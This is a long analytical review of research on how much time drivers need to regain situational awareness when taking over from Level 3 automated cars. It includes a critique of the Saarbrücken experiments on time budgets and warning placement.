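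In a later SWOV simulator experiment, reported in *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* (Vlakveld, van Nes and colleagues, 2018), 50 people played a computer game on a tablet while the car drove itself. The drive lasted about 45 minutes and passed eight latent hazards, none of which materialised. Before each one, the car requested a takeover, and manual driving began 4 seconds later for one group and 6 seconds later for the other. Drivers with 4 seconds looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%, a statistically significant difference.

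Two seconds can matter this much because drivers use part of the budget before they look at the road. Someone who needs 3 seconds to stop playing and look up has 1 second of viewing left from a 4-second budget and 3 seconds from a 6-second one, which is three times as long. In the Delft clips, people learned which lanes the other cars were in as the viewing time increased from 1 to 3 seconds. For a driver who looks up after 1 second, the same increase in budget lengthens the viewing time only from 3 to 5 seconds.

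Vlakveld and Vissers's 2015 report suggests a second reason. Experienced drivers rely on learned patterns, such as what tends to happen near a bus stop, and may need a moment to reactivate them after doing something else. To test this, the SWOV researchers interrupted video clips for 5 seconds with a list of words to read aloud. Drivers missed more latent hazards than in uninterrupted clips if the video resumed 2 seconds before the hazard could develop, but not if it resumed 4 or 6 seconds before. These drivers recovered sooner than the tablet players, probably because they had lost sight of the road for only 5 seconds and had nothing to put down. Vlakveld and colleagues warn that the clips cannot show how long the impairment lasts in real traffic.

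Six seconds was probably not enough either, since drivers given that long still missed about half of the hazards. However, comparing the two time budgets does not show how many hazards an attentive manual driver would have looked at. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator study by Samuel and colleagues (2016) that did include manual drivers. In that study, drivers taking over from automation needed at least 8 seconds to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when in control of the car.

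### Ready to steer before knowing the traffic

Drivers are usually ready to steer well before they have checked the traffic. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed both in a study involving the German insurers' accident research organisation and the Technical University of Braunschweig. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 drove on a simulated motorway in four groups. One group drove manually, one monitored the automation, one read on a tablet and one played Tetris. Kuehn and colleagues report the time by which 90% of a group had reacted, rather than the mean.

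Among the Tetris players, 90% had looked at the road within 3–4 seconds of the request, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6–7 seconds, and had switched off the automation within 7–8 seconds. It took 12–15 seconds for 90% to look at a mirror and at the speedometer, glances that Kuehn and colleagues treat as signs of awareness. At 120 km/h, the car covers 400–500 m in that time.

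Kuehn and colleagues recommend a time budget of more than 8 seconds, or 267 m at 120 km/h, if at least 90% of drivers are to react correctly. In their measurements, 8 seconds was enough time for drivers to switch off the automation but not to first look at a mirror, so the figure is too short to use as an estimate of how long drivers need to understand the traffic.

The 12–15 second figure should also be interpreted with care. The manual drivers received a warning at the same points, and the Tetris players looked at the mirror up to 5 seconds later than they did. So 90% of the manual drivers had checked the mirror only after at least 7 seconds, although they had been driving all along. Some of the delay must therefore reflect when drivers had a reason to use the mirror, not how long they took to regain awareness. Distracted drivers also braked no later than manual drivers in response to a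 critical event, and kept no less distance from the car in front. They drove somewhat more slowly after the request, which may have partly made up for what they did not know about the traffic. The automation also helped, because it kept braking and steering until the driver took over, and stopped the car if the driver did not do so within 10 seconds, as it had to for some drivers.

Drivers may also take over without checking their mirrors. In the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers asked 97 simulator drivers to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. The drivers looked mostly at the road and the speedometer, and rarely at the mirrors. Some began driving before they had put their phone task aside, so their takeover times were short although their attention was still divided. However, both scenarios required only a change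 of speed, either after a roadworks sign or when congestion cleared, and the same drivers might have used their mirrors before a lane change.

In the Volvo test-track experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers given 9 seconds and drivers given 18 seconds took about the same time to look ahead, end their task and put their hands on the wheel. The drivers given 18 seconds therefore had nearly all of the extra 9 seconds to look at the road and drive before they reached the obstacle.

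A much longer budget might also let drivers plan. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues compared handovers of 5 and 50 seconds at the University of Nottingham. Sixteen drivers each completed four simulator drives in a motorway traffic jam moving at 40 mph (64 km/h), playing Tetris during two of the drives. They could not take over early, so everyone in a condition had the same warning time. The jam cleared just before the handover.

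After the 50-second warning, drivers sped up sooner and averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph after the 5-second warning. The gap had largely closed by the end of the minute. The length of the warning made no significant difference to how steadily they kept their lane over that minute, or to the measures of where and how widely they looked. Surprisingly, lane position took time to settle only after the drives without Tetris, up to 25 seconds with the short warning. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept drivers more alert.

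They also conclude that the longer warning improved situational awareness, but the data do not establish this. Nobody asked the drivers what they knew, and the eye tracking showed no clear difference. Accelerating promptly on an empty road suggests that a driver has understood that the jam is over, but it reveals little about awareness of other cars, because hardly any were left on the road.

### From seconds of viewing to a time budget

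Lu and colleagues point out that their 7-second threshold for counting cars agrees with earlier simulator research in which 7 seconds was enough for a basic takeover. This agreement is weaker than it looks because viewers already have their eyes on the road when a clip starts, whereas drivers given 7 seconds to take over must also look up and move the car. Gold and colleagues' own results also suggest that 7 seconds was too short for distracted drivers.

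One could estimate the total time budget by adding the time needed to look up to the time needed to view the traffic. If a slow driver takes 3–4 seconds to look up, as among the German Tetris players, 7 seconds of viewing implies a budget of 10–11 seconds, and 12 seconds of viewing implies 15–16. But watching clips differs from driving, so these estimates could be too low or too high. The participants were young, alert and undistracted, and knew that they would have to report the scene, so Lu and colleagues think that their experiment may have underestimated the time needed. However, participants had to remember every car from 80 m behind to 120 m ahead and mark it on a plan of the road, which is much more than a driver needs to do to avoid a broken-down vehicle. The effect of holding the wheel is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who steered remembered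 hazardous cars better than passive viewers did, and another in which they detected hazards more slowly.

Eye-tracking results have a different weakness, because a driver can watch a hazard without understanding that it requires action. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Victor and colleagues in which drivers had to supervise an almost perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes. About a third of them then crashed into a stationary object. These drivers said they had expected the car to deal with it, and had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. No warning preceded the object, so the result does not predict what happens after a takeover request, but it shows that keeping drivers' attention on the road is not enough if they misunderstand who is driving.

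The awareness a driver needs also depends on the manoeuvre. A driver who brakes in lane needs to know about the obstacle and, ideally, the car behind, while one who changes lane needs to know how fast the cars in the next lane are approaching. If one of those cars is 40 m back and 20 km/h faster, it will draw level in about 7 seconds, and a driver who has noticed its position but not its speed may think the lane is free. A time budget based on counting cars may therefore be longer than necessary for braking but too short for changing lane. Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general figure because the time needed depends strongly on how complex the traffic is.

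## Experiments on non-driving tasks and traffic density

The time a driver needs to take over depends partly on the traffic and partly on the non-driving task the driver has to stop. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How task demands influence driver behaviour in conditionally automated driving*, varied both, together with the time budget. They found that the non-driving task affected how soon drivers reacted, while the traffic and the time budget affected how long drivers then took to process the scene. Drivers with less time cut this stage short.

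### More lanes and more cars

Si and colleagues varied traffic complexity by changing which lane the car was in at the time of the takeover request. Drivers had two adjacent lanes to check from the centre lane, but only one from a side lane. Situational awareness improved with longer time budgets, then levelled off at 7–9 seconds in the centre lane and 5–7 seconds in the side lane. Drivers in the centre lane also took longer to process the scene and had a shorter minimum time to collision.

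Drivers' awareness may still be incomplete when it levels off. Drivers looked less thoroughly at low-priority parts of the scene to save attention for the takeover, so they may have stopped learning once they knew enough for the manoeuvre. That would help explain why their awareness levelled off sooner than that of the people who watched Lu and colleagues' clips, who had to report every car and got better at placing them for up to 12 seconds.

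Short time budgets reduced the minimum time to collision most after tasks that were both visually and mentally demanding. One likely reason is that looking up from such a task takes a larger share of a short budget.

The number of cars matters as well as the number of lanes. In earlier simulator experiments, drivers took over more slowly and less well with about 30 vehicles per kilometre in the next lane than with none. They may not have spent all of that extra time understanding the traffic. A driver at 90 km/h who wants to merge into a row of cars travelling at 80 km/h gains only 11 m on them during a 4-second time budget. A car alongside at the takeover request will still be close behind when the budget runs out, even if the driver noticed it immediately.

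Junctions and pedestrians also make city streets more complex. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 drivers take over in a simulator, on motorways and in the city, after listening to music, watching a video, or reading news and summarising it aloud. Takeovers took longer in the city, by 0.68 standard deviations of the differences between each driver's city and motorway times. Only 12 drivers had valid data for this comparison, so the effect is only just significant (t = 0.683 × √12 ≈ 2.4, against a threshold of 2.2).

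### Why results on task type conflict

Drivers in Liu and colleagues' study also took longer to respond after the video and the news than after music, but these differences were smaller (0.33 and 0.50 standard deviations) and not significant by the same calculation. Response times hardly differed between the video and the news. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, likewise found no significant difference in reaction time between a work task and an entertainment task.

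Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, did find a difference, with drivers responding fastest after playing Tetris, which occupies both the eyes and the hands. This result is hard to reconcile with two earlier meta-analyses they cite, in which handheld and visually demanding tasks lengthened takeover time.

On a German test track, thirty-six people rode through a staged traffic jam at up to 60 km/h in a car that a hidden second driver controlled from the back. They played Tetris, watched a nature documentary, and read a text and typed a summary of it, spending about 15 minutes on each task. When asked to take over, they took an average of 5.7 seconds to switch off the automation after Tetris and 6.8 seconds after either of the other tasks. Eight of the 94 recorded takeovers lasted more than 10 seconds, four of them after the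 film. The drivers saw no hazard when the request came, so they had little reason to hurry.

Shi and Bengler attribute the result to how closely each task resembles driving. Someone who switches tasks must drop the old task's rules and activate the new one's. Tetris, like driving, requires a person to keep track of where things are and respond in time, so less has to change when switching from one to the other. Watching a film occupies the eyes but requires no spatial judgement or response.

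A simpler possible explanation is that a laptop takes longer to put away than a tablet. Participants played Tetris on a tablet but used a convertible laptop for the other two tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the device from that of the task.

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies tasks by their visual, auditory, motoric and mental demands. This classification is more informative than labels such as "work" or "entertainment". Wan and colleagues' work task was to read news and send messages, and their entertainment task was to watch videos and answer questions about them. Both tasks occupied the eyes and required thought, which may be why reaction times did not differ. Text entry, one of Gomaa and colleagues' tasks in Saarbrücken, also occupies the hands, whereas music leaves both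 eyes and hands free.

Tasks also differ in how much they absorb drivers. Shi and Bengler asked drivers how absorbed they were during each task, and Tetris and the film scored higher than reading and typing. Absorption did not correlate significantly with takeover time, but with only about 30 usable takeovers per task, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The effects of holding an object or sitting back can continue after the driver has formally taken over, and takeover time measured up to a button press does not capture them. One driver in the test-track experiment had moved the seat back to type. After the request, the driver put the laptop away and switched off the automation within 6.2 seconds, but then could not reach the accelerator. The driver pulled the seat forward with one hand while steering around an inflatable car with the other, and never looked in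 a side mirror. TRL (2021), a British transport research organisation, also noted in a review of automated lane keeping that drivers move their seats into more relaxed positions.

Neither acceleration after the takeover nor time to collision with the inflatable car differed significantly between the three tasks. Only 24 drivers had usable time-to-collision data, so a real difference in that measure could have gone undetected.

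### Tasks that drivers choose themselves

In most experiments, researchers assign participants one task, but people behave differently when they can choose for themselves. In the RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019), which followed drivers over a week of simulated Level 3 journeys, the smartphone was the most popular choice, and drivers quickly came to trust the automation.

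*Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared assigned and freely chosen phone use in a driving simulator at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Thirty-two drivers aged 19 to 45, 27 of them men, each completed 16 short drives. In eight drives, they had to use an assigned type of app (video, audio, gaming or social media). In the other eight, they could use any app and switch at any time.

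Each drive lasted 3 to 5 minutes. The car was travelling at 90 km/h in the middle of three lanes when it requested a takeover because of a construction zone 100 or 200 m ahead, giving drivers a time budget of 4 or 8 seconds. Drivers had to merge into the right lane, where seven cars were travelling at 80 km/h about 80 m apart. Wang and colleagues recorded where drivers looked in the 20 seconds before the request and asked them afterwards about trust, engagement and readiness.

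| Median per drive | Assigned app | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Types of task in the last 20 s | 1 | 2 |
| Looks at the traffic or dashboard | 1 | 0 |
| Share of looks on the phone | 94.7% | 100% |
| Engagement in the task (out of 100) | 80 | 84 |
| Trust in the automation (out of 100) | 71 | 78 |
| Readiness to take over (out of 100) | 62 | 52 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. They suggest that drivers assigned a single task watch the road slightly more and feel readier than they would in everyday use. Part of the difference in gaze may instead have arisen because drivers assigned an audio app could listen while looking at the road.

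After the takeover request, sideways acceleration and how sharply the car turned were more strongly related to the share of glances at the phone when drivers had chosen their own tasks than when tasks were assigned. The relationship with collisions also differed significantly between the two settings, but the relationships with reaction time and minimum time to collision did not. Experiments with assigned tasks may therefore give inaccurate estimates of how distraction affects steering, even where their estimates of its effect on reaction time are about right. Wang and colleagues do not report mean takeover times, so their results do not show whether free choice of tasks made drivers slower to take over.

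The time since a driver last switched between apps also helped to predict several measures of takeover performance, as did the number of switches and the number of different tasks. The time budget was one of the most important predictors of when drivers changed lanes and of the minimum time to collision.

### Predicting the response from gaze and awareness

Wan and colleagues tested whether drivers' eye movements before a takeover request predicted how quickly they would respond, which could allow a car to give slow drivers more time. They issued requests with a 5-second lead at 100 km/h (139 m), on an open motorway or before an exit, with no obstacle in either case. They measured the time until drivers pressed a "takeover" button on a touchscreen. Of the 42 participants, 27 had usable data.

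Wan and colleagues combined three eye measures from the 5 seconds before the request into a situational awareness score. Longer saccades (rapid eye movements between points) raised the score, while larger pupils and longer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one point) lowered it. The three measures had nearly equal weights, between 31% and 36%. Drivers with higher scores pressed the button sooner. Wan and colleagues report that this correlation was significant but do not give its size.

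The score also contributed 29.4% to the predictions of a machine-learning model, more than age, gender, driving experience, task or road situation. That percentage measures how much the model relied on the score, not how much of the variation in reaction time the score explains. The model classified 18 of 22 test cases correctly (81.8%), compared with 16 for the next best model. The test cases were a random fifth of all takeovers, so the training data probably included other takeovers by most of the same drivers.

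The score is also a doubtful measure of drivers' awareness of the traffic. Wan and colleagues call it a proxy. Before the request, drivers were reading, typing or watching videos, so their eye movements may reflect those tasks more than the road. Pupil size also changes with screen brightness.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* used a larger sample and measured more than gaze. At Delft, 57 drivers completed 466 usable takeovers in a simulator, on a two-lane motorway with a crash 7 seconds ahead. Traffic density was 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before the takeover request, drivers did a memory task, watching a box change position and pressing a button when its position matched one shown up to two steps earlier. The researchers focused on how well the driver's state predicted the takeover, and did not report separate effects of traffic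 density or memory load.

The researchers first predicted each outcome from characteristics such as age and driving experience. They then added either situational awareness or "spare capacity" (how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover), supplemented by gaze measures. The table shows how much each addition reduced the prediction error.

| Outcome | Adding awareness | Adding spare capacity |
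|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Time to first deliberate input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |

Drivers who had felt alert before the request pressed the button sooner, and those who often looked at the road returned their gaze to it sooner. Once drivers had to decide what to do, spare capacity was the better predictor, and drivers with little spare capacity steered and braked more abruptly. Neither addition significantly improved the prediction of the minimum time to collision.

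Drivers rated their capability and the difficulty of the takeover only afterwards, which may partly explain the results for spare capacity. A driver who had just braked hard may have judged the situation more demanding because of the braking. The timing also means that a car could not use these ratings before a request.

Adding spare capacity to driver characteristics reduced the root-mean-square error of predicted takeover time from 1.31 to 1.15 seconds, which is still about a sixth of the 7-second budget. An error of this size matters for proposals to adapt the budget to the driver, such as the one in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

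## The 2025 Saarbrücken experiment with budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds

Gomaa and colleagues recommend that a car adapt its time budget to the surroundings, giving drivers 8 seconds where these are simple and 12 where they are complex. They base this on their Time Budget Study, a simulator experiment run largely by DFKI, a German research institute for artificial intelligence. Drivers took over about one second later with 12 seconds than with 4, and felt less hurried. The extra time had no significant effect on where they looked, so the recommendation is based mainly on differences between country roads and town, regardless of the budget.

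### Twelve takeovers with nothing in the way

Gomaa and colleagues tested 42 drivers and kept the data of 37. The drivers' mean age was just under 25. Each driver went through 12 takeovers, one for every combination of three time budgets, two kinds of road and two non-driving tasks. Because every driver faced all three budgets, a few habitually slow drivers could not make one budget look worse than another.

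The speed limit was 70 km/h everywhere, so the budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds corresponded to 78, 156 and 233 m of road. The country roads were fairly straight, with little or no traffic and few signs. The town had narrower lanes and much more traffic, along with bus stops, construction sites and many signs, some of them irrelevant to driving. Gomaa and colleagues classed the country roads as low in complexity and the town as high.

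In one non-driving task, a visual search, drivers looked for a letter L among rotated Ts on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. In the other, called peripheral detection, they pressed a button beside the seat whenever a red dot appeared on the simulator's centre screen. That screen also showed the road, so in half of the takeovers drivers were already facing the traffic when the request came.

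About a minute before each request, the experimenter told the driver to start a task and concentrate on it. The car then signalled the request with a sound and on the screen, with a countdown of the seconds remaining. Drivers took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If they did not, the automation stopped when the countdown ended. There was no crash or obstacle ahead.

Drivers then drove manually for 40 to 60 seconds. During this time, a slow vehicle, such as a tractor, appeared ahead, and they were free to overtake it. Once the car was driving itself again, they rated their workload aloud on the NASA-TLX. They also completed a fully manual drive as a baseline.

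### Three times the budget, one second more

Gomaa and colleagues used the time left at takeover as their measure of takeover quality. Subtracting it from the budget gives the takeover time.

| | 4 s budget | 8 s budget | 12 s budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time left | 1.27 s | 4.61 s | 8.27 s |
| Implied mean takeover time | 2.73 s | 3.39 s | 3.73 s |
| Share of the budget used | 68% | 42% | 31% |
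| Distance left at 70 km/h | 25 m | 90 m | 161 m |

The budget had a very large reported effect on the time left when drivers pressed the button (partial eta squared of 0.93, out of a maximum of 1), but most of that effect arises because a longer budget automatically leaves more time. If every driver had pressed the button after exactly 3 seconds, the time left would have been 1, 5 and 9 seconds, and the effect would have looked even larger although nobody had behaved differently. The longest budget was 8 seconds longer than the shortest and left drivers 7 more seconds, so they took only 1 second longer to press the button.

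Time left is also a weak measure of takeover quality, because a driver who presses the button immediately, without looking up, has the most time left. Gomaa and colleagues interpret it as the buffer that drivers chose to keep, and they mention that some drivers let the whole countdown run out. This was harmless because the road ahead was empty.

A delay of one second fits earlier results. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over later when the situation is less urgent. On the Volvo test track, where drivers also used buttons, doubling the budget from 9 to 18 seconds delayed takeovers by only 0.6 seconds.

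The 4-second limit itself may explain part of the difference in takeover times between the 4- and 8-second budgets. With the 4-second budget, the automation stopped after 4 seconds whether or not the driver had responded, so no takeover time could be longer than that. Suppose that takeover times with the 8-second budget followed a lognormal distribution with the reported mean of 3.39 seconds and standard deviation of 2.44 seconds. Counting every time above 4 seconds as 4 would lower the mean to about 2.7 seconds, the average with the 4-second budget. Under these assumptions, the limit alone could produce the difference, even if drivers responded no faster with the shorter budget. This explanation is tentative because the paper gives the same standard deviation for 8 and 12 seconds, which may be a misprint.

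### What drivers looked at and how they felt

The time budget had no significant effect on gaze entropy (p = 0.68) or on the share of looks at traffic signs (p = 0.81), the speedometer (p = 0.35) or the mirrors (p = 0.36). It also did not significantly affect how much drivers varied their speed or moved the steering wheel.

Of the six NASA-TLX ratings, only time pressure changed significantly with the budget, and only between 4 and 12 seconds. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.07 to 1.61 points, so the true difference could be very small. A countdown from 4 seconds probably feels more hurried than one from 12, regardless of how it affects driving.

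The EEG index of workload did not change significantly with the budget, the road or the task, but this is not evidence that workload stayed the same. Gomaa and colleagues took the method from the aeroplane landing game, whose players hardly moved. After inspecting their recordings, they concluded that drivers' movements had made the workload values inconclusive and that the method is not ready for use in driving.

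Gaze differed most clearly between taking over and driving manually throughout. The share of looks that went to the mirrors was about half as large after a takeover as in manual driving, at 4.05% compared with 7.66% on country roads and 3.45% compared with 7.39% in town. This agrees with the delayed mirror checks that Kuehn and colleagues found.

When Gomaa and colleagues tested the three mirrors separately from signs and the speedometer, they found no significant difference between manual and takeover driving (p = 0.26). Drivers directed a larger share of their looks at signs after a takeover than in manual driving. Gaze entropy, lane keeping, speed and steering did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

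If the fall in mirror checks reflects lost awareness, a time budget long enough to restore awareness should raise the share back towards the manual level. The experiment detected no such rise between the 4-second and 12-second budgets.

### Where the advice departs from the results

The recommendation of 8 and 12 seconds starts from solid evidence that takeovers differ between town and country roads. Drivers rated takeovers in town as more mentally and physically demanding, and reported more effort and time pressure. In town, they also directed a smaller share of their glances at the mirrors (3.59%, against 4.60% on country roads) and varied their speed more. They strayed further from the middle of the lane on country roads.

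To justify a longer time budget in town, the experiment would have to show that going from 8 to 12 seconds helps drivers more there than in the country (a statistical interaction), not only that town driving is harder. Gomaa and colleagues tested for this interaction in time left, speed, steering, the EEG and all their gaze measures, and found none. They also report no interaction for workload, but the statistic they print for it (45.71, p < 0.001) is the one for the main effect of surroundings, so the actual result is missing.

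The researchers conclude from the lack of interactions that the surroundings should determine the time budget, regardless of what the driver was doing. That doesn't follow, because if a longer budget has the same effect in town as in the country, these data give no reason to set different budgets for the two. The non-driving task did not interact with the budget either, yet the researchers treat that result as a reason not to adapt the budget to the task.

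The discussion also contradicts the results in several places.

| Measure | Reported result | Discussion or conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at signs | More on country roads | More in town |
| Looks at mirrors | Fewer in town | Fewer on country roads |
| Gaze entropy | Higher in town (1.77 against 1.70) | Higher on country roads |
| Variation in speed | Greater in town | Greater on country roads |
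| Lane keeping | No test of the budget reported | Better with longer budgets in town |

Mixed-up labels may explain the first four rows. The companion experiment on head-up and head-down warnings classifies the town as the simple environment because cars drive more slowly there, so "high complexity" has opposite meanings in the paper's two experiments.

The mistakes still matter because the advice depends on them. Drivers looked at signs less in town, where there were more of them, but Gomaa and colleagues argue that drivers need 12 seconds there because they look at more signs and so have more to process. Looking less could indicate overload, which would also be a reason to give drivers more time. However, looks at signs cannot test the advice if more looks and fewer looks both count in favour of 12 seconds.

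Gaze entropy has a similar problem. Gomaa and colleagues treat higher entropy as a sign of better awareness and more efficient scanning, but the study they cite, *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* (Shiferaw, Downey and colleagues, 2018), suggests the opposite. Nine people drove a real car on a closed track for up to two hours, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a night without sleep. Lack of sleep raised their gaze entropy, and each increase of one percentage point, measured as a share of the maximum possible entropy, was associated with 7% higher odds of leaving the lane. Shiferaw and colleagues think that drivers who scattered their glances widely looked too rarely at the road just ahead.

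Tired drivers on an empty track are a poor model for alert drivers in town traffic, where looking around is more useful. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and treats both extremes of entropy as abnormal, very low values as tunnel vision and very high values as disorganised search. By that standard, a rise from 1.70 to 1.77 in town does not show whether awareness improved or worsened.

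A reversed label cannot explain the claim about lane keeping, because Gomaa and colleagues report no comparison of lane deviation between budgets. They compared it between roads and between manual and takeover driving. They also suggest that about 8 seconds may be enough for hazards in simple surroundings, although this experiment contained no hazards.

### Why time may still matter

None of this shows that 4 seconds is as good as 12. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the common error of treating a failure to detect a difference as proof that there is none. Gomaa and colleagues come close to making this error. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether the non-driving task matters, but three sentences later they write that it may make no difference to drivers' ability to take over.

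*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a proper way to show that an effect is negligible. Researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, which for this experiment might be a change of one percentage point in mirror looks. They then run two tests, one to rule out a difference that large in each direction, and may call the conditions equivalent only if both succeed. Gomaa and colleagues report no such test, and they do not give the average looks for each budget that a reader would need to attempt one.

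A rough calculation suggests that 37 drivers would be too few to pass it. The share of looks at mirrors varied between drivers with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. If the change from one budget to another varied as much, a simple comparison of two budgets would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.9 × 3.4 / √37 ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

Mirrors received only about 4% of looks after a takeover. The experiment would have failed to detect a rise to 5%, a quarter more mirror checks, more than half the time.

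The main limitation is that drivers hardly used the extra time, and a larger sample would not change that. They could take over whenever they liked, and on average they did so after 2.7 seconds with the shortest budget and 3.7 seconds with the longest. From then on they were all driving on an open road, and it made no difference whether one second or eight remained on the countdown, so the experiment in effect compared people who had taken over one second apart.

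The measurements may also have understated any benefit. A driver who ignores the mirrors for the first 5 seconds and then checks them normally lowers the average over a 50-second stretch by only a tenth. Budgets should matter most in those first seconds, when a driver may already have to change lane or brake. The experimenters did not pause the simulation at that point to ask drivers what they knew about the traffic.

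Other features of the design made a short budget easier to cope with than it would be in everyday use. Drivers doing the peripheral detection task did not have to look up from a tablet. Gomaa and colleagues also acknowledge that, after a few rounds, some drivers could roughly predict when the next request would come.

Experiments test the value of extra seconds more directly when they fix the moment manual driving begins and place something worth noticing just after it. The SWOV experiment in *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* did this, and its drivers looked at more latent hazards with 6 seconds to take over than with 4.

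### The best case for 8 and 12 seconds

Even these data are fairly strong evidence against a 4-second budget. If the car had been due to reach an obstacle at the end of the budget, the average driver with 4 seconds would have had 25 m left and needed emergency braking, at 7.6 m/s², to stop in time. With 8 seconds, braking at 2.1 m/s² would have been enough.

Increasing the budget from 8 to 12 seconds helps the average driver much less than increasing it from 4 to 8, but it protects slow drivers. Someone who takes 7 seconds to respond at 70 km/h has 19 m left with an 8-second budget and 97 m with a 12-second one. The wide spread of takeover times in the experiment suggests that such drivers are not rare.

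The results of Kuehn and colleagues support the 12-second figure, since it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of their drivers playing Tetris to look at a mirror and the speedometer. However, the results do not support a difference between simple and complex surroundings. The study used five motorway situations designed to differ in complexity, and the type of situation only slightly affected how fast drivers reacted.

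The best evidence for adapting the time budget to the surroundings comes from Si and colleagues. Their results support giving drivers about 2 seconds more in the centre lane, where there is more traffic to check, than in a side lane. Both lanes were on the same kind of road, and the results do not show that town driving needs 12 seconds.

Gomaa and colleagues recommend 12 seconds mainly for requests without a hazard. A car approaching the end of its mapped area, for example, can easily announce this 233 m ahead. The strongest argument for the longer notice here is that it delayed the average driver by only a second. It also made drivers feel less rushed. But the same argument applies equally to country roads, where they recommend only 8 seconds.

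## The 2025 Saarbrücken experiment comparing head-up and head-down warnings

Gomaa and colleagues ran a second experiment, the Display Type Study, on where the visual part of a takeover request should appear. Its 29 drivers missed 3 of 116 head-up warnings, shown in their forward view, and 15 of 116 head-down warnings, shown on a screen beside the steering wheel. They also steered better after the head-up warnings. The researchers still recommend head-down warnings for emergencies, although their data hardly support this recommendation.

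### Why the location of a warning might matter

The case for head-up displays comes from studies of manual driving. In Horrey and Wickens's *Driving and Side Task Performance* (2004), 22 people drove a simulator while doing a task with phone numbers, and responded more slowly to unexpected hazards when they used a head-down display. Gomaa and colleagues cite other studies in which head-up displays improved vehicle control and reduced workload, although drivers did worse on their side tasks.

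Those drivers were already watching the road, so a head-up display was close to where they were looking. A Level 3 driver may be looking at a tablet instead. Shi, Chai and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers’ takeover performance* that central vision covers only about 5 degrees of a visual field about 180 degrees wide. Outside that area, people notice movement but struggle to make out text or icons. A driver typing on a tablet may therefore miss an icon on the windscreen as easily as one on the dashboard.

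A sound can alert drivers wherever they are looking, which helps explain why drivers in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues took over faster when the warning included a sound or vibration. In their statistical model, a visual warning made no significant difference to takeover time.

The warning's location may still matter once the driver has noticed the request. Reading a head-down warning keeps the driver's eyes off the road for a moment longer than reading a head-up warning, which the driver can do while facing the hazard. But a head-up warning can also hold the driver's attention, which is called attention tunnelling, so a driver may be slow to register a broken-down vehicle even while facing it.

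### Eight emergencies in under a quarter of an hour

Gomaa and colleagues tested 33 drivers and kept the data of 29, whose mean age was just under 27. Each driver completed two simulator drives of about seven minutes each, partly in the country and partly in town. The car requested a takeover for crashes, a police operation, a broken-down car and other obstacles. The reported statistics imply eight requests per driver, or one about every 100 seconds, so drivers could expect another soon.

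Between requests, drivers used a hand-held tablet to type the names of cities or to do the letter search from the experiment on time budgets. This made the test demanding, since holding a device lengthened takeover times by an average of 1.33 seconds in the studies Zhang and colleagues compared. The warning came 7 seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle. It appeared either in the middle of the simulated road view, to imitate a head-up display, or on a second, otherwise black tablet 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. The head-up warning stayed in a fixed place and, unlike augmented-reality displays, did not mark objects on the road. Drivers took over with the same steering-wheel button as in the companion experiment, drove past the hazard and pressed the button again to hand back control.

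Gomaa and colleagues describe a sound for the companion experiment on time budgets but none for this one, so the warnings were apparently silent. The results may therefore not apply directly to the many cars on the market that combine a visual warning with a sound.

Country roads counted as complex in this experiment, though not in the companion one, because their average speed limit was higher than in town (70 km/h compared with 30 km/h).

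### Missed warnings account for most of the gap

| | Head-up | Head-down |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 116 | 116 |
| Missed requests | 3 (2.6%) | 15 (12.9%) |
| Mean takeover time, misses left out | 2.59 s | 2.78 s |
| Mean takeover time, misses counted as 7 s | 2.71 s | 3.32 s |
| Correlation with the ideal path | 0.66 | about 0.46 |

When drivers responded, they did so only 186 milliseconds sooner to a head-up warning (2,593 against 2,779 ms). At 70 km/h, a car covers 3.6 m in that time. The gap grows to 618 ms when the researchers count each missed request as 7 seconds:

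head-up: (113 × 2,593 + 3 × 7,000) / 116 ≈ 2,707 ms

head-down: (101 × 2,779 + 15 × 7,000) / 116 ≈ 3,325 ms.

Misses thus account for about 70% of the gap. The analysis that found a significant effect of the display on takeover time (p = 0.005) also includes them, and Gomaa and colleagues report no such result without them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that drivers overlooked head-down warnings than that they responded to them slowly.

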